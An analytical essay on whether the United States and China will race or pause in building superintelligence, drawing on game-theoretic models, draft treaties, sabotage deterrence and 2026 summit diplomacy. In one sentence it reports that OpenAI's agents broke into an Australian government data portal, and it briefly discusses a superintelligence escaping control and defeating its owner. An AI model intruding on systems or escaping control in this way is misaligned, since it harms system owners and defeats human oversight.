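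A race to build superintelligence could lead to war. Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons, which otherwise deter an attack. China would therefore see an American project as a threat to its existence and might strike the data centres before the project was finished. It might not strike if it hadn't grasped what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The Americans could try to hide the project, but data centres that large are easy to see and use a great deal of electricity. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

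Spying creates a similar problem for the United States. If China can steal the research, it keeps up and the United States gains little from its effort, but if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

The premise that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage also makes loss of control more dangerous, because a system that could defeat any army could defeat its owner's. A lead is likely to become decisive only if capabilities jump too fast for rivals to copy, which would leave researchers little time to adapt their methods of control.

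Even an obedient superintelligence could end a democracy. The few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their own country as the country had over its rivals, so a coup would be much easier. Racing increases this risk because the government would build the system quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government would still race to build superintelligence. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. The United States therefore builds, because that seems less risky.

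On the same numbers, the government should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent confident that China won't build. If war or a coup raised the danger of building to 40 per cent, 60 per cent confidence would be enough. This is why Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, and think a treaty could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

Treaty verification must reveal enough to reassure each side without exposing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be easier for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would be separate from everyday uses of AI. But a lab can use the same chips to train a new model and to serve customers, so the separation may be less clear than they expect.

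*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty of this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Even one of OpenAI's small open models from 2025 took about five times as many operations to train as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They think the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will doesn't exist.

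The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to governments that accept its premises. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a large but temporary advantage has less reason to fear an attack, and one that has never taken superintelligence seriously has none. The argument is therefore strongest against people who already want a crash programme.

### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be before two states preferred to pause. Each state in their model either races or pauses, and four quantities determine the result:

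- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far one state is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- uncertainty, σ, which is how loosely the outcome depends on who is ahead.

A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* in a catastrophe. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing state that wins has none. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains 0.15 on its rival, because it drops the precautions that slow it down.

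Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Each has an even chance of winning if both make the same choice. If one races alone, its chance rises to 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 82 per cent. These are a state's expected payoffs for three values of *C*:

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
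| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

If the cost is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 4, each does best by matching the other's choice. If the cost is 10, each does better by pausing, even if its rival races.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the exact turning points. Let *r* be the risk from racing, which is 0.15 here, and let *B* be *r*/σ, which is 1.5. For level states, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

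*C* ≥ *W*(1 − exp(−*B*)) / 2*r* − 1,

which gives 1.6. Pausing is best whatever the rival does if

*C* ≥ (1 − *r*)*W*(exp(*B*) − 1) / 2*r* − 1,

which gives 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four "worlds" by which outcomes are stable. The last two columns show the costs at which each world occurs in this example, for states that are level and for states with a gap of 0.2 between them.

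| World | Stable outcome | States are level | One is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A state with a clear lead gives up less by pausing. A leader that is 0.2 ahead and pauses still has a 62 per cent chance of winning even if the laggard races. At costs above 3.6, the laggard also prefers to pause, and neither state has to trust the other. At costs between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's pause by racing.

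### What the cost measures

With *W* at 1, a rival's safe win is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, so *C* is how much worse a government considers a catastrophe than losing. A turning point of 1.6 seems low if the catastrophe is human extinction. But a government that considered foreign domination as bad as extinction, like the one in Katzke and Futerman's example, would have a *C* of 0. It would race in this model even if it could imagine nothing worse than extinction.

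The two papers reach different conclusions about such a government because they mean different things by restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, one state always wins in the end, so even if two states pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually dominating the other.

If a moratorium stopped both projects, each state's payoff would be the value it places on today's balance of power. A state that broke the moratorium undetected would be certain to win, with an expected payoff of 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If *C* is 1, that payoff is 0.70, so a government would keep the agreement only if it valued today's balance at more than 0.70. If *C* is 4, the threshold falls to 0.25. Governments that are fairly content with their position would find a moratorium easier to keep than those that hope to overtake a rival.

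The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk. If a pause still left a 5 per cent risk, the cost at which evenly matched states could sustain it would rise from 1.6 to about 2.

The 15 per cent risk is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues base it mainly on Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers about AI in general, which doesn't show how much danger a race would add. At a risk of 5 per cent the turning points are 2.9 and 5.2, and at 30 per cent they are 0.6 and 21. A more dangerous race makes a shared pause easier to sustain and a lone pause harder, because the model treats every skipped precaution as extra speed.

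Two of the paper's seven authors, including Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. This affiliation doesn't affect the formulas, which anyone can check. It matters more for the claim that governments increasingly see the danger, because that claim depends on which evidence the paper includes. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the new safety institutes, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but doesn't mention that Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

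### A danger that only a joint decision removes

RAND researchers reach a less hopeful result about states that act alone. In the model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, each of two countries chooses a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a probability *x* of getting there first, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

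(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2, the left-hand side is 2.4. At a cost of 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. At a cost of 4, two careful countries get 6 each, and one that accelerated alone would get 4.4, so neither has a reason to accelerate if the other is careful.

However, mutual acceleration is also stable at a cost of 4, and no higher cost would change that. Once one country accelerates, both bear the full cost, so the cost does not affect the other's decision, as in Tan's model. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a cost of 8.9 is enough to make pausing alone worthwhile, because a careful state that wins despite its rival's head start builds a safe system.

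The two models therefore differ on whether a frightened state would ever stop first, but in both, two frightened states can stop together. Abraham and colleagues think stopping together requires a shared assessment of the danger and a way for each country to see what the other is doing. They assume that both countries have the same information about the risks, and list differing perceptions among the things their model leaves out.

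They also consider a longer race in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn returns from ordinary AI until then. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries careful, as long as they earn more in the meantime when both are careful than when both hurry. OpenAI's revenue in 2026 suggests this condition may not hold, since customers paid more when new products arrived. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, adds dangers that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

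### How decisive the advantage would be

All these results depend on what the winner gains. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who have argued against racing to AGI, doubt that a lead would last, partly because rivals could steal the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also cites James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could protect their deterrent with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

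These doubts strongly affect whether states can pause. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the catastrophic harm needed for evenly matched states to sustain a pause falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Below a *W* of about 0.39, a shared pause is stable at any level of harm. Convincing a government that first place would bring less than it hopes could therefore work as well as convincing it that a catastrophe would be worse than it thinks.

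The doubts also weaken part of *The Manhattan Trap*, since a rival that expected to catch up would have less reason to start a war. Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to think an attack unlikely. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons and seem unlikely to risk war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

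### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, proposed that states could use the threat of attack to prevent a race. They wrote that a state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks on training runs and bombing data centres if those failed. They modelled the proposal on nuclear deterrence and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

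The threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing even if the sabotage would probably fail. Take the evenly matched states in the example above, with a catastrophe cost of 1. Racing alone is worth 0.57 and a shared pause 0.50. If sabotage wrecked the racer's project and let the rival win safely, the racer would get 0. A 13 per cent chance of successful sabotage would then make racing alone the worse choice. If the racer saw no difference between a catastrophe and losing, a 28 per cent chance would be enough.

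Unlike the other routes to restraint, the threat of sabotage can deter a government that doesn't believe in the danger of losing control. That government only has to believe that its rival would attack.

A rival's threat to stop a superintelligence project deters only if it is believable. The rival would have to notice the project in time, although AI capabilities are much harder to count than missiles. It would also have to accept the risk of war with a nuclear power, which it would do only if it took superintelligence very seriously. The threat isn't believable while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. If they came to fear it, the threat would become believable, but the war that Katzke and Futerman warn about would also become plausible.

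Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves worried, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In terms of the four worlds, such officials would have a low *C* because they hate defeat, even if they saw the danger clearly.

### What the two governments have said

Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's essay on pacing. TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier* reports that he wanted to keep the American lead over China and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". In the model's terms, he was claiming that *W* is 1. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

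Beijing rejected the calls too, describing them as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the United States and the world, so China may have been objecting to his description of it more than to the idea of slowing down. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the foreign ministry, complained that "confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

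The governments were already talking by then. After Trump visited Beijing in May, Guo announced that the two leaders had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

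The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another round of talks in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Both say the purpose of the talks is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage mentions the speed of development.

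After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others. Three days later, he and the American companies signed the Accord, which also set no limit on the speed of AI development.

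The channel could still reduce the risk of war by mistake. Without it, if American agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal, Beijing could not quickly find out whether the attack was deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

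The talks went a little further in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xi again asked for AI to stay under human control.

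Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", giving a reason he had not stressed in September: "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for him and noted that he did not specify what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

### Is China racing?

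Americans who argue for speed assume that China would otherwise build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public conduct to suggest a sprint. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a race came mostly from American technology companies and others linked to the United States. The American government hasn't always acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China.

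Some evidence supports the other side. In 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A government could also be running a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

If China isn't racing, the record fits none of the four worlds exactly. In Subversion, the leader is cautious and the laggard races, but here the leader would be racing and China, the laggard, would not. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states have the same view of the cost, so their model doesn't cover a case in which one government fears or ignores the technology while the other pushes ahead.

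### Preemption or Trust

The public record most resembles Preemption. Both countries keep developing AI, and the American president has said that he won't slow down. But two states that race because they distrust each other would behave the same way. Trust and Preemption differ in whether each government would pause if the other did, and neither government has publicly offered to do so. Some lab leaders have come closer, such as Hassabis, who favoured a pause if every competitor joined.

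Trump's reasoning also points to Preemption. He gave the American lead as a reason not to pause, but in the model a lead makes pausing easier. A leader that is 0.2 ahead should pause whenever the cost exceeds 1.4, even if the laggard races. If the American lead is that large and Trump believes the winner takes everything, his refusal to pause suggests that he put the cost below 1.4.

Trump may be overestimating the American lead, though. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might give China about six months to catch up, half the shortest lead Trump claimed. A smaller lead would make a pause riskier for the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence gives him more room to approve talks with China. Chan also considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

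The actual loss from a catastrophe doesn't affect any of these choices until it happens. If two level states both believe the loss would be 1 when it would really be 10, each expects to gain 0.28 from racing, but the true expected value is −1.08. If only one knows the truth, it pauses and the other races. The chance of catastrophe then falls only from 15 per cent to 12, because the racer will probably win. As with the firms in the earlier models, the danger depends largely on the less worried side.

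Whether states race also depends on how much they think the winner gains. At a perceived cost of 1, evenly matched states race if they think the winner takes everything, but can sustain a pause if they estimate the winner's advantage at 0.7. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" may therefore do as much to keep the race going as any doubt he has about the danger.

Domestic politics also affects what a president expects to lose. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that they treat each country as a single actor, although elections push leaders towards short-term decisions. KJZZ reported that when Trump announced the guardrails, he was under pressure over growing technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction. If those pressures changed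 his mind, the guardrails may address hacking and outages without limiting the pace of development.
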